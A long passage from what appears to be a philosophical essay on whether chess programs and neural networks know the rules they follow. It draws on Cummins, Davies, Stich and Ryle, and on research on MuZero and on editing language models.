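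Cummins still holds that the basic explanations in cognitive science appeal to the instructions a system executes, since without them its knowledge would never affect its behaviour and it would have no representations. He objects to calling these instructions knowledge. Storing a rule also doesn't ensure that a system acts on it. A programmer could save the complete Laws of Chess as a text file next to an engine, but the file wouldn't affect the engine's moves unless some routine read it. Dennett had made a similar point about a sheik who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but reads no English. The sheik possesses the information in it, but not in the way that a computer must possess the information it uses to choose a move.

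### From strategy to legality

A program that learns from its results could collect evidence against the advice "Deploy the queen early" by losing, but no number of losses would be evidence against the rule for how the knight moves. So it isn't obvious what it would mean for a rule of the game to be open to evidence.

The relevant evidence is about which game the players are playing. Suppose an opponent moves a knight three squares along a rank and one to the side, and the arbiter lets the move stand. The arbiter may have made a mistake, or the game may be a variant of chess. A person who knows the rules can consider both explanations and change her mind about which moves are legal. A conventional engine usually can't do this. The engine rejects the move because it isn't on the list that its move generator produced.

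With evidence understood in this way, Cummins's argument carries over to legality:

1. A system knows a rule only if it represents the rule, can use it as a premise and can revise it in response to evidence.
2. To execute an instruction that does what a rule requires, a system need not represent the rule.
3. The move generator of a conventional engine consists of instructions that the engine executes.
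4. So the fact that an engine has a correct move generator does not show that it knows the rules of chess.

The argument is compatible with an engine knowing a good deal about legality in particular cases. When the generator runs, it creates a representation in the system, a list of moves, which the engine uses in something like reasoning. For example, the engine lists its opponent's legal replies to a capture, finds one that takes its rook, and gives the capture a low score. Engines also record whether each side has lost the right to castle. An engine can therefore represent that White can't castle in this game without representing the rule that a king which has moved may not castle. If Cummins is right, it is more accurate to credit a conventional engine with information about which moves are legal than with knowledge of the rules that make them legal.

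The three knight programs differ in the same respect. The table program represents 336 facts about particular squares and executes an instruction to look them up. It does no reasoning, so it can't use those facts as premises. If a programmer added a routine that searched for squares from which a knight attacks both the king and the queen, the program would use the same facts as premises. So whether stored information meets this condition depends partly on the rest of the program.

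In the offset program, the eight pairs of numbers are also data. They are closer to a rule, since each pair applies to every square. But the rule also says that a knight must stay on the board, and the program only executes that part, by checking for the edge, without representing it. If the programmer had forgotten the check, the program would have no belief about edges to correct.

The rule-reading program represents the rule and uses it as a premise, deriving each legal move from the rule and the facts of the position. Like Cummins's novice, it has to infer what the table program can look up, and it is likely to be slower. It also has to execute rules for drawing inferences. Steiner (2005), in *Mental Explicitness*, notes that even the firmest defenders of explicit representation, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, make an exception for some rules. If a system had to consult a rule before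 applying any rule, it would need another rule for applying that one, and so on without end.

As described, the rule-reading program accepts whatever file it receives, so it doesn't meet the condition about evidence. Strictly applied, Cummins's conditions imply that none of the three programs knows how a knight moves. At one point, though, he says the evidence condition applies if the system is a learner, which might exempt a program that never learns anything. Other programs could meet the condition. The 2019 work on inductive general game playing asked programs to work out a game's rules from records of play, and a program that did this could revise a rule that conflicted with a new record.

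### A routine that lists moves and a rulebook

Jacques Pitrat, who published the first paper on a general game-playing program in 1968, described two ways to give such a program the rules. The programmer can write one subroutine that lists the legal moves and another that recognises a win. The main program can call these subroutines but cannot examine their contents. Alternatively, the programmer can define a language for describing games and write the rules in it. The program can then examine the rules as well as apply them, which Pitrat wanted because the rules might contain hints about how to play well.

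One advantage of the second method is that a program can answer general questions about the rules, such as whether a knight always moves to a square of the opposite colour. If the files and ranks are numbered from 1 to 8, the colour of a square depends on whether the sum of its two numbers is odd or even. A knight changes one number by 2 and the other by 1, so the sum changes by an odd number, 1 or 3, and the colour always changes. A program with suitable rules of inference could derive this from the rule for the knight, and the proof holds for a board of any size. A program that had only a routine for listing knight moves could check all 336 of them on the usual board, but it would have to start again for a larger one, where the routine might not work.

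Checking every case isn't practical for most questions about chess. For example, it follows from the rule that pawns only move forward that a pawn can never return to a square it has left. A program with only a black box would have to search for a counterexample one position at a time, and there are far too many positions to check.

The rule-reading program can also adapt to a changed rule. Suppose that knights now move three squares in one direction and one to the side, which changes a 2 to a 3 in the rule file. The table program needs a new table with 280 entries. The offset program needs eight new pairs, and if it numbers the squares from 0 to 63, someone also has to check that its edge test still works with longer jumps. The rule-reading program needs no change to its code. If it can reason about the rule as well as apply it, it can also work out that a knight now always stays on squares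 of its original colour, since each move changes the sum of its coordinates by 2 or 4.

Adaptability is one aim of the people who build general game players. The *IJCAI09 Tutorial* (2009), a conference introduction to the field, suggests a game computer that lets its user change the rules to play any variant of a game. The *AAAI'08 Tutorial* (2008) describes the General Game Playing Initiative, which offers the Game Description Language, matches between programs and a basic player anyone can download.

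How easily a person can make the change shouldn't count for much. A programmer can also edit the code of a conventional engine, and if the code is well organised this may take no longer than editing a rule file. But such an edit can't enable the engine to compare the old rule with the new one, or to work out what would happen under a rule that isn't in force. For that, the program has to have the rules as data. Cummins says something similar about diagnostic systems, where the distinction between rules and instructions matters only if the system is supposed to alter its own rules.

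A program that has a rule file may not use these possibilities. Many strong general game players have used the file mainly to generate legal moves for large numbers of trial games, then chosen the move that led to the best results. The part that chooses moves uses the rules much as Pitrat's main program would use a black box.

This exposes a difficulty for Cummins. By his reasoning about program files, one could say that the part that reads the rule file is only an interpreter, and that the chess player it produces executes the rules without representing them. Whether the program represents the rules depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. If the same system that chooses the moves can also use the rules as premises, it seems reasonable to say that it represents them. If one part reads the file and only passes lists of moves to another, then only the first part represents the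 rules, and it is true but not very informative to say that the whole program represents them.

### Procedural knowledge

Many people will feel that Cummins asks for too much. An engine that has correctly worked out the legal moves in millions of positions surely has some knowledge of the rules, even if it can't reason about them. AI researchers once had a long dispute over whether to represent knowledge as procedures, which are programs that apply it, or as declarative statements. As Cummins tells it, they concluded that the choice depended on which was convenient for the task, and in 1976 Drew McDermott, who later defended lookup tables against Block, told his colleagues never to mention the subject again.

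Programmers can encode a rule as a procedure or as a statement, and for an engineer the choice may well be purely practical. An engine that ran a million steps of inference to find each list of moves would be too slow, and a general game player with its rules fixed in code couldn't take on new games, as it is meant to. But being able to choose either form doesn't show that the resulting programs have the same knowledge. A program with the procedure can apply the rule, while one with the statement can also reason about it, if it has the means.

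Cummins considers the reply that CHESS has procedural knowledge of its rule just because it executes the rule. He admits that ordinary speech allows this to some extent, since people say a system "knows how" to do something even when it has no explicit rules for it. But nobody says that a rubber band knows how to stretch. He would reserve the term "procedural knowledge" for cases where a rule like FIXIT's is in memory.

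The comparison with the rubber band is not very convincing. A rubber band responds directly to a pull, whereas the instructions in a move generator operate on a representation of the position and supply results to a search that compares possible moves. That is a much better reason to speak of knowledge, and Cummins himself accepts that CHESS represents the position. He also says that knowledge ceases to be knowledge when it becomes procedural, that is, when rules turn into instructions. That would be a strange thing to say about a grandmaster who no longer thinks about how knights move. Cummins could reply that she can still state the rule, and so still has it as a premise. But then it is hard to know what to say about someone who plays faultlessly and can't state it. Gilbert Ryle denied that knowing how to do something consists in knowing any statements, so on his view Cummins is looking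 for the wrong thing.

Spitzer argues instead that the calculator's circuits do represent how to do arithmetic. She follows Fred Dretske, who held that a representation must carry information about something and have the function of carrying it. A person who knows how to do a flip-turn in swimming has learned something, so know-how involves information, and Spitzer thinks the structures responsible for the know-how carry that information. The circuits get their function from the engineers who designed them for arithmetic. Natural selection and learning can also give structures their functions, so the same argument could be made for trained networks.

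The step about function is doubtful. The engineers gave the circuits the function of adding, but it doesn't follow that the circuits also have the function of carrying information about how to add, any more than a key has the function of carrying information about how to open a door. Spitzer also agrees that a system doesn't use its tacit representations the way it uses explicit ones, so she and Cummins could agree on everything that an ordinary move generator can and can't do, and still disagree about whether to say that it represents the rules.

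### What counts as explicit

Cummins's distinction seems to need a clear line between a rule that a system has in memory and one that it merely executes. This line is not very firm in computers, which store instructions and data in the same memory. A compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, can turn either into the other. The offset program's eight pairs are data if it keeps them in a list, but if a compiler replaces the list with eight separate additions, the same numbers become parts of instructions. It would be strange if this change affected what the program knew.

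Steiner describes two accounts of what makes a representation explicit. According to Fodor and Pylyshyn, a system explicitly represents something if a distinct physical unit encodes it through the unit's structure, roughly as a sentence encodes a thought. Fodor held that a thought could cause behaviour only if the system represented its content explicitly. David Kirsh, Andy Clark and Hugh Clapin emphasise access instead. For Clark and Clapin, information is explicit if the system can easily access it and use it in various ways, whatever form it takes in memory.

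Steiner rejects both accounts. He thinks the first requires neat, stable symbols that brains probably don't contain. The second confuses the presence of information with its accessibility, so it treats information a system could retrieve as if it were already in use. It also excludes information that only one specialised part of a system can use, even if it is physically present and affects behaviour. He proposes that a system explicitly represents something at a given time if it then contains a distinct structure whose occurrence has the function of carrying that content. The structure doesn't need its own boundary and can share parts with other structures, as long as they don't overlap completely.

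This may be a good account of when information is physically present, but access seems more important to whether a program knows the rules. Access comes in degrees and depends on the question. The table program can find in one step where a knight on d4 may go. It would need another routine to go through the whole table to answer a question about all knight moves, and it doesn't have the information to answer one about larger boards. The rule-reading program may take longer to answer the question about d4, but with enough rules of inference it can answer all three. Turning the eight offsets from data into instructions matters only if it prevents some other part of the program from using them.

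So there may be no exact point at which a program stops merely executing a rule and begins to represent it, but that is not a good reason to give up the distinction. In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy complains that people destroy concepts like belief by demanding that they apply precisely in every possible state of the world, when such concepts are meaningful only within approximate theories. A rubber band and a program that proves theorems about the knight's move differ enough for an approximate theory to distinguish them.

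A trained network is harder to classify. The computer executes instructions for multiplying and adding, which could be the same whether the network played Othello or translated French. The weights are data for those instructions, much as a program file is data for an interpreter, so their presence in memory doesn't show that the player has access to a rule. According to Steiner, a single weight usually stores parts of many contents at once, so it can affect behaviour without explicitly representing any one of them. If a rule of chess is present in the weights, it is in how they jointly organise the processing, and Martin Davies's criterion for tacit knowledge concerns this kind of organisation.

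## Tacit knowledge of rules

In the 1960s Noam Chomsky argued that everyone who speaks a language knows its grammar, although hardly anyone can state it. For example, English speakers agree that John does the pleasing in "John is eager to please" and that other people do it in "John is easy to please", though few learned a rule about this. Chomsky thought speakers could understand such sentences, including ones they had never heard, because they had a system of rules in their minds that they were unaware of. Philosophers call this tacit knowledge. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language*, all sides accept that such knowledge, if it exists, differs from ordinary knowledge because people have little or no conscious access to it and can rarely state it.

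A program that contains no statement of the rules of chess might know them in the same way. But Quine's question about equivalent grammars applies here too. If two sets of rules allow the same moves, what makes it true that a system tacitly knows one and not the other? The philosophers Gareth Evans and Martin Davies looked for the answer in how the system's processing is organised.

### Evans's miniature language

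In *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981), Evans imagined a language with ten names, "a" to "j", and ten predicates, "F" to "O". Each sentence consists of one predicate and one name, so the language has a hundred sentences. Sentences with "a" are about John and those with "b" are about Harry. "F" means bald and "G" means happy, so "Fa" means that John is bald.

One theory of this language has a hundred axioms, one for each sentence. The axiom for "Fa" is that "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald, and nothing connects it with the axiom for "Ga".

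A compositional theory, which builds the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its parts, needs only 21 axioms. Ten deal with the names (for example, "a" refers to John) and ten with the predicates ("F" applies to things that are bald). The last covers every combination of the two, making a sentence true if and only if its predicate applies to whatever its name refers to. Together these imply that "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald.

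The two theories agree on what every sentence means, so anyone who understands the whole language fits both. Evans thought one theory could still be right about a particular speaker and the other wrong. If the hundred-axiom theory is right, she has a hundred separate dispositions, each with its own cause. If the compositional theory is right, a single state helps to explain how she understands all ten sentences that contain "a", and she has a similar state for every other name and predicate. Wright (1986) explains that, on this view, a satisfactory theory of meaning has to reflect the causal structure of the physical states, presumably in the brain, that make up the speaker's dispositions.

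Evans proposed looking for this structure in how people learn and lose a language. Suppose a learner has met "a" with every predicate and "F" with every name, which takes 19 sentences. If she has a state for each word, she should understand the other 81 without further teaching, whereas she would still have to learn them if she has a separate disposition for each sentence. Similarly, a speaker who loses the name "a" after a brain injury should have trouble with all ten sentences that contain it, whereas a speaker with a hundred separate dispositions could lose only "Fa".

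### Davies's criterion

Davies turned Evans's idea into a general account of knowing a rule. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, presents it as a middle position between conforming to a rule and having an explicit statement of it. A system tacitly knows a rule that takes it from certain inputs to certain outputs if it meets three conditions:

- Semantic description: the inputs and outputs stand for something.
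- Causal systematicity: one component of the system, a "causal common factor", is at work in all the transitions that the rule covers and explains why they share a pattern.
- Syntactic structure: the inputs have some physical property in common that brings this component into play.

The knight programs meet the semantic condition, because their inputs and outputs stand for squares. One way to check whether they also meet the causal condition is to look at the moves that take a knight one square to the right and two up, such as a1 to b3 or d4 to e6. There are 42 of these moves, because the knight can start on any of seven files and six ranks.

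In the table program, each of the 42 has its own entry. If someone deletes the entry for d4 to e6, the program loses that move and keeps the other 41. In the offset program, a single pair of numbers produces all 42, and deleting it removes them all. By Davies's criterion, then, the offset program tacitly knows that a knight may move one to the right and two up, and the table program does not, although their answers agree until something damages them. The same test gives different results again for two other ways of storing the knight's moves:

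| How the program stores the moves | Part removed | Moves lost, out of 336 |
|---|---|---|
| One entry for each pair of squares | One pair | 1 |
| One entry for each starting square | One entry | 2 to 8 |
| Eight offsets | One offset | 42 |
| A written rule | The rule for the knight | 336 |

Davies described a process as causally systematic relative to a particular pattern, so whether a program tacitly knows a rule for the knight depends on which pattern of moves the rule describes. The program with an entry for each starting square has a common factor for the moves from d4, but none for the moves that go one to the right and two up. The offset program has eight common factors, one for each direction. Of the four programs, only the one with the written rule has a single factor that covers every knight move.

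The offset program also uses a single check for the edge of the board. Applying eight offsets to 64 squares gives 512 results, and this check rejects all 176 that are off the board. So by Davies's criterion, though not by Cummins's conditions, the program tacitly knows that a knight must stay on the board.

On Davies's account, a compiler that replaces the list of offsets with eight separate additions doesn't change what the program knows, because removing one addition still eliminates 42 moves. Working out all the moves in advance and saving them, as laura_core does, does change what it knows, because the finished table has a separate entry for each move, even though it gives the same answers. McDermott's procedure for turning a working program into a lookup table would likewise destroy the common causes. The lack of common causes is a reason to deny that Block's chess table knows the rules,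 and it is more specific than Block's complaint that the machine's processing isn't rich enough.

### Damage and learning as evidence

Counting lost moves can mislead. The table program would lose all 336 moves without the instruction that looks up entries. That doesn't show that the program tacitly knows how a knight moves, because the same instruction would return bishop moves if the table contained them. The instruction explains why the program gives answers, whereas a common factor has to explain why the answers fit the pattern.

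The physical layout of memory can also give a false result. If the table stored all the moves in one direction next to each other, a fault in that part of memory could remove exactly those 42 moves, even though the program handles each one separately. An offset program with a spare copy of its list might lose no moves when someone deletes an offset from the original. The effects of damage are evidence of how the processing works, and an investigator may have to try several kinds of damage before drawing a conclusion.

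How a program learns is another kind of evidence. A program that extracts an offset from each move it sees could learn all 336 knight moves from eight well-chosen examples, while one that records moves in a table would have to see all 336. But a program could extract the offsets while learning, use them to fill in a table, and then delete them. It would learn like the offset program but break like the table program. Evans could expect the evidence from learning and from loss to agree about a speaker, because she goes on using the states she acquired. For a program whose training is over, the pattern of loss seems a better guide to what it knows now.

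### Neural networks

Davies (1990) denied that neural networks of the usual kind could have tacit knowledge, because he thought they failed the condition of syntactic structure. These networks represent an item as a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern varies with context. In Budding's example, the pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" probably differs from the one in "a cup of coffee". If the inputs about coffee have no physical property in common, nothing ensures that the same component processes them all. A chess network would have this problem if a knight on d4 produced different internal activity in every game.

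Budding argues that the condition is too strict for current language models. These models first convert each word into a list of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. She would require only that inputs with similar meanings be represented by similar lists, and that this similarity lead the network to process them in the same way.

For evidence that it does, she cites an experiment by Meng and colleagues (2022), who altered weights in a middle layer of a language model so that it would place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Such edits usually carried over to paraphrases and left most unrelated answers unchanged, which is roughly what one would expect if a common factor had changed. If the model had memorised each sentence about the tower separately, changing one answer should not have affected the others.

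Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some of the edits failed to carry over, and some affected answers they shouldn't have. Hase and colleagues (2023) also found that editing other parts of the network worked about as well as editing the part where Meng's method had located the fact. So the method may not have found the common factor, or the factor may extend over several layers.

This result is also hard to apply to the rules of a game. The location of the Eiffel Tower is a single fact that people can express in many ways. Changing it is like changing the entry for d4 in a program with one entry for each starting square. To show that a network tacitly knows how knights move, an experimenter would need an edit that changed their moves from every square. In Othello-GPT, researchers have instead found separate rules that each cover a limited set of cases.

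### Stich's subdoxastic states

Even if a network has a common factor for all knight moves, one can doubt that this amounts to knowledge when nothing else in the network can use it. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, gives a reason for this doubt. He calls a psychological state subdoxastic if it helps to cause beliefs but isn't a belief.

One of Stich's examples comes from Julesz's experiments on depth perception. Julesz showed people two identical patterns of random black and white dots, one to each eye. When he moved a section of one pattern sideways, they saw that section in front of the rest or behind it, depending on the direction. Some state in them must have registered the difference between the two images, but they could report only that some dots looked nearer than others. Stich thinks that whatever stores the grammar of a person's language is like this. People can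 sort new sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical ones after a few examples, but they can't say how they do it.

According to Stich, subdoxastic states differ from beliefs in two ways. A normal adult can report her beliefs when asked, but not her subdoxastic states. Beliefs, unlike subdoxastic states, are also "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can lead to any other, given suitable further beliefs. Suppose a speaker's language system contains a rule r, and she comes to believe that if r is a rule of her language, Chomsky is seriously mistaken. She won't conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, though a linguist who also believed that r was a rule probably would.

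Evans accepted much of this. He contrasted a rat that avoids a food that once made it ill with a person who believes that the food is poisonous. The person can avoid the food, warn her friends about it or feed it to an enemy, depending on what she wants, whereas the rat is only disposed to avoid it. Evans thought that tacit knowledge of a language is like the rat's disposition, because speakers can use it only to speak and understand that language.

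Stich's example about Chomsky has a counterpart for the knight programs. In shogi, the Japanese form of chess, a knight can jump only forwards, two squares ahead and one to the side. Suppose someone tells each program that if a knight may move two squares to the right and one up, the game is not shogi. The rule-reading program, if it can draw such inferences, could combine this with the rule in its file and conclude that it isn't playing shogi. The offset program has the pair "two to the right, one up", but uses it only to calculate destinations, so it can't draw the conclusion. By this test, its knowledge of the knight's move is as isolated as a speaker's knowledge of grammar. The test is close to Cummins's condition that a system must be able to use what it knows as a premise.

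The counterpart of conscious access is harder to identify, and philosophers disagree about how much access matters. A later reply to Stich with the same title as his paper, *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, considers someone who has conscious access to a principle of syntax but can't use it in inference. She is disposed to judge that the principle is true, and she believes that if it is true then Chomsky is mistaken, but she is not disposed to infer that Chomsky is mistaken. If access is enough for belief, she still believes the principle. A program that passed the shogi test but wasn't conscious would be the opposite case, and anyone who thinks belief requires conscious access would have to deny that it believed anything.

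Some philosophers also reject Stich's description of speakers. Waights Hickman, in *(Implicit) Knowledge, reasons, and semantic understanding*, argues that speakers have rational access to their knowledge of what words mean and how meanings combine, and calls this knowledge implicit rather than tacit. If she is right, people's knowledge of meaning is a poor model for a program that uses its rules only to choose moves.

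### Whether the criterion is too easy to meet

Davies's criterion may also be too generous. A drinks machine might have one button for tea, another for coffee, and a switch for milk. The same valve adds milk to either drink, so if an engineer disconnects it, both come out black. The position of the switch stands for a request, one component handles every such request, and the switch sends the same signal each time. The machine therefore seems to meet the criterion for tacitly knowing that a customer who asks for milk should get it, a conclusion few people would accept.

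A defender can point out that the criterion excludes some things. A rubber band fails the semantic condition because a pull on it doesn't stand for anything, and Block's chess table fails the causal condition despite its perfect record. But the drinks machine still passes, even though it is simple.

A better reply is that the criterion was an answer to Quine's question. It selects which of several equivalent sets of rules to credit to a speaker who already understands a language. It was not a test of whether something understands anything at all. On the view Wright describes, the speaker's dispositions are dispositions to form beliefs about what sentences mean, and the drinks machine forms no beliefs. One could therefore also require the common factor to produce states that the system can use as it would use beliefs. The knight programs would then fail along with the drinks machine, since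 they return a list of squares and stop. A conventional chess engine would do better, since its search reasons from the lists its move generator supplies. An engine could then have tacit knowledge of the rules even if the rules themselves never serve as premises.

This requirement makes the criterion a much more plausible account of knowledge, but leaves open how much a system must use the results. The criterion also loses some of the damage test's simplicity, because an investigator would have to study what happens after the common factor has operated.

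Budding sets aside the question of whether "knowledge" is the right word. She wants to explain what networks do and predict the effects of changing them, and for that it is enough that they have common factors. In *ChatGPT knows a lot, but does it have real knowledge?*, an interview for her university's news site, Cursor, she accepts that tacit knowledge is a limited form of knowledge.

### Facts and the word "knowledge"

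Davies, Stich and Cummins could agree on every fact about the offset program. It loses 42 moves when someone deletes an offset, and it can't use that offset to work out that it isn't playing shogi. If Davies then says the program tacitly knows a rule, and Cummins says it merely executes one, they disagree about how to use the word "knows", which more experiments on the program won't settle.

Other disagreements depend on facts not yet established. Investigators can find out whether a particular network has one component for all knight moves or separate components for different squares. Whether human speakers store the rules of a grammar at all is also a factual question. Stich assumed that they do for the sake of his example, but said he doubted it.

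Stich's dispute with Gilbert Harman shows that a disagreement can be about both words and facts. Harman held that people use the stimulation of their retinas to infer how far away things are, and that since inference starts from beliefs, these stimulations must be beliefs. Stich was willing to call the process inference, but he concluded that inference can start from states that are not beliefs. For him, the important question was whether the ordinary boundary between beliefs and other states marks a real psychological difference. If it does, anyone who follows Harman will need a new word for the states that people used to call beliefs. Similarly, someone who says that the offset program and the rule-reading program both know that a knight may move two to the right and one up will need another way to say that only the rule-reading program can draw conclusions from it.

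## Knowing how to play

Cummins and Stich both ask whether a system can use a rule as a premise. Most chess players don't reason from the rules during a game, and some may not be able to state them all, yet hardly anyone would deny that they know how to play. If knowing how to play is a distinct kind of knowledge, a program might have it without representing any rule.

### Ryle's regress

*The Concept of Mind* (Ryle, 1949) distinguishes knowing how to do something from knowing that something is the case. People can forget how to tie a reef-knot, just as they can forget that the German for "knife" is "Messer". But nobody speaks of believing how to tie a knot. One can also ask for someone's grounds for accepting a statement, but it makes no sense to ask for the grounds of her skill at cards.

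Ryle was attacking what he called the "intellectualist legend", the view that anyone who acts intelligently first considers some instructions and then carries them out. On this view, a chess player must run through the relevant rules in her head before she can make a correct move. Ryle's main objection is that this leads to an infinite regress:

1. Suppose that a person acts intelligently only if she first considers a suitable rule, and considers it intelligently.
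2. Considering a rule is itself something she can do intelligently or stupidly. At the chessboard, for instance, she might call to mind a cooking recipe.
3. So before she considers the rule, she has to consider another rule about which rule to consider.
4. The same goes for that other rule, and so on without end.
5. So she can never begin to act intelligently.

Since people do act intelligently, Ryle rejects the supposition. He adds that rules are general, so someone who has the right one in mind still has to apply it to the particular case. A soldier doesn't become a shrewd commander just by agreeing with Clausewitz's principles of strategy.

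The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes another version, which Ryle adapted from Lewis Carroll in 1946. A student accepts the premises of an argument but doesn't see that the conclusion follows. His teacher gets him to accept that if the premises are true then so is the conclusion, but he still doesn't see it. Adding more statements won't help, because he lacks the ability to draw the inference. Ryle concluded that "knowing a rule is knowing how." The rule-reading knight program gives his conclusion some support, because it has to execute its rules of inference.

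### The chess learner

Ryle's example of knowing rules is a boy learning chess. Before he has heard the rules, the boy might make a legal knight move by accident, and a spectator might not be able to tell from the move that it was random. He then learns the rules by heart and recites them to himself as he plays. Soon he follows them without thinking. Eventually he may forget how to state them, and can then teach a beginner only by making correct moves and cancelling the beginner's wrong ones. Another boy could learn without hearing the rules, by watching others play and noticing which of his own moves they reject.

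According to Ryle, being able to recite the rules is neither necessary nor sufficient for knowing how to play. He says a boy knows how to play if he normally makes the permitted moves, avoids the forbidden ones and protests if his opponent makes a forbidden move. These conditions give three tests for a program. As before, s is the game so far and W(s) is the set of legal moves after it.

- The repertoire test: can the program play any move in W(s) when there is a good reason to play it?
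- The avoidance test: does the program keep to W(s) when it moves? Soundness is the strictest version, since it allows no exceptions, whereas Ryle asks only what the boy normally does.
- The protest test: if an opponent plays a move outside W(s), does the program signal that the move is illegal? It must also accept the moves inside W(s), or it could pass by objecting to everything.

A program can pass one of these tests and fail another. A program that has a correct move generator but always plays the first move on the list will pass the avoidance test, but it may never castle, even when castling is the only good move. Shannon's random player also keeps to the rules but has no way to object when its opponent breaks them. A programmer could easily add that ability by checking the opponent's move against the move generator's list. A program that only checks other players' moves would pass the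 protest test without being able to play.

A single game can't show whether someone knows how to play. *The Concept of Mind* also describes a drunkard who makes the one move that wrecks his opponent's plan. The spectators put it down to luck if most of his other moves break the rules, he wouldn't repeat the move in the same situation, and he can't describe the threat to his king. Ryle concludes that knowing how is a disposition that shows itself in many ways, and that we discover it by asking what a person could and would do. This is convenient for studying programs, because an experimenter can set up any position.

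Ryle thought that intelligence takes more than good performance. A well-regulated clock keeps good time and a well-drilled circus seal does its tricks flawlessly, but he denied that either is intelligent, because they satisfy standards without applying them. Someone who acts skilfully is ready to notice and correct her lapses and to learn from what she does. A program whose weights no longer change looks more like the seal than like such a person.

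Requiring continued learning of anyone who knows the rules would be too strict, because the boy in Ryle's example still knows them when obeying them has become second nature. But he also corrects beginners and objects to his opponent's illegal moves, applying the rules as standards. The protest test therefore seems the most revealing of the three, although even this test isn't conclusive. Someone could extend Block's chess table with an objection to every illegal move, and it would then pass by looking up the answers.

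### The opposing view

Intellectualists hold that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. Navarro (2021), in *Knowing how to*, credits Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson's 2001 paper with starting the current debate and calls their proposal highly contested. Simplified, their view is that someone knows how to do something if there is a way w of doing it and she knows that w is a way to do it.

They reply to Ryle's regress that using knowledge needn't involve deliberately considering it. A driver who brakes at a red light uses her knowledge that the light is red without stopping to contemplate it. If considering a fact isn't always an intentional action, it doesn't always require know-how of its own, and the regress doesn't start. Stanley later argued that automatic mechanisms can end the regress, though *Problems with Intellectualism* disputes that this adequately explains skilled action.

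A conventional chess engine has a mechanism of this kind. When it reaches a bishop, it calls the routine for bishops without having to consider which routine is appropriate. So a mechanism can stop the regress. But the mechanism consists of instructions that the engine executes, and Ryle could say that the engine's know-how, if it has any, lies in that mechanism.

Intellectualists also have to explain why knowing a fact about how to do something often isn't enough to know how to do it. Suppose a swimming instructor points to a swimmer and tells a pupil, "That is a way you could swim too." She is right, and the pupil believes her, but he would still drown if he fell into the pool. Stanley and Williamson answer that he must know this fact in a practical way, under what they call a practical mode of presentation. Critics find this notion obscure, and some suspect that it presupposes the know-how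 it is supposed to explain.

Carlotta Pavese tries to clarify the notion by comparing it to a computer program. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she proposes that someone who represents a task practically breaks it down into instructions they can execute. If they can perform each of the smallest steps and combine them, they can perform the whole task.

The two views agree about some programs, such as a language model that correctly states the rule for castling and then castles through check. Ryle would say that it can't apply the rule, and Stanley and Williamson could say that it doesn't know the rule in a practical way. They may disagree about a program that passes all three tests. On Ryle's view, nobody needs to find a statement of the rules inside it, although he might still compare it to the seal. On Stanley and Williamson's view, it doesn't know how to play unless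 it knows some fact about how to play, which brings back the dispute about what it takes for a program to know a fact.

Pavese's proposal might seem to support crediting engines that have move generators with know-how, because their code breaks down the task of finding legal moves into steps that the machine can execute. Cummins would reply that the engine executes those steps without representing them. An intellectualist who wanted to use the proposal in this way would have to explain why Cummins is wrong.

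### What MuZero had to learn

AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor at DeepMind, learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search uses these to explore what might happen after different moves. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, explain that the search also relies on a simulator, a separate component that implements the rules. MuZero does without the simulator inside its search:

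| What the search needs to know | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| What position follows a move | The simulator updates the board | A learned function updates a list of numbers |
| Which moves are available | A mask removes illegal moves at every position in the search | A mask removes illegal moves only at the position actually on the board |
| Whether the game has ended | The search stops and takes the result from the simulator | The search can continue past the end, using the network's own estimates |

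MuZero's learned model has three parts. The representation function, h, turns the positions observed so far, o₁…oₜ, into a list of numbers called a hidden state, s⁰. The dynamics function, g, takes a hidden state and an imagined move, a, and returns the next hidden state. The prediction function, f, takes a hidden state and returns p, a probability for each move, and v, an estimate of the result:

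s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)
sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)
pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

(The dynamics function also predicts points scored along the way, which matter in video games but not in these board games.)

For example, suppose MuZero has White and considers the moves e2e4 e7e5 from the starting position. It applies h to the position to get s⁰, applies g to s⁰ and e2e4 to get s¹, and applies g again to s¹ and e7e5 to get s². Then f uses s² to suggest White's next move and estimate who will win. The program doesn't move a pawn on a stored board at any point during this process. In chess and Go, it runs 800 of these simulations before each real move, and it favours the moves the search tried most often.

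The hidden state needn't match the board because nothing in the training procedure compares the two. Training takes a position from a finished game and applies g to the next five moves played. At each step, it compares p with the moves the search preferred at that point in the game, compares v with the final result, and adjusts all three functions to reduce the differences. If a pawn's location made no difference to these predictions, the hidden state could leave it out. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the program is free to "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning".

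MuZero matched AlphaZero's strength in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. In Go, it also played as well as a search that used a perfect simulator when both had up to ten seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as the searches in its training.

Schrittwieser and colleagues say that MuZero achieved this "without any knowledge of the game rules". This reasonably describes how it looks ahead, but the whole system relied on code that implemented the rules. That code supplied the mask, updated the board after each real move and determined who had won. The designers also coded chess moves as a starting square, a destination and a possible promotion. This coding includes many moves that the rules forbid, so the network still had something to learn about legality.

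### Decoding the hidden state

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) tested whether the board could be reconstructed from MuZero's hidden states. They trained versions of MuZero on 9-by-9 Go and on Gomoku, in which players take turns placing stones and win by getting five in a row. Alongside each version, they trained a decoder, a network meant to reconstruct the board from the hidden state.

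The decoder usually reconstructed the stones accurately when the hidden state came directly from a familiar position, though in Gomoku some blurry stones appeared in the wrong places. It did worse on positions from the earliest training games, which the fully trained program no longer encountered. The researchers also applied the dynamics function repeatedly to the moves of real games and compared the decoded boards with the true ones. The decoded boards were still good after a few moves but were blurry by twenty moves. Errors generally accumulated with the depth of look-ahead, as one might expect from a model that was trained to look only five moves ahead.

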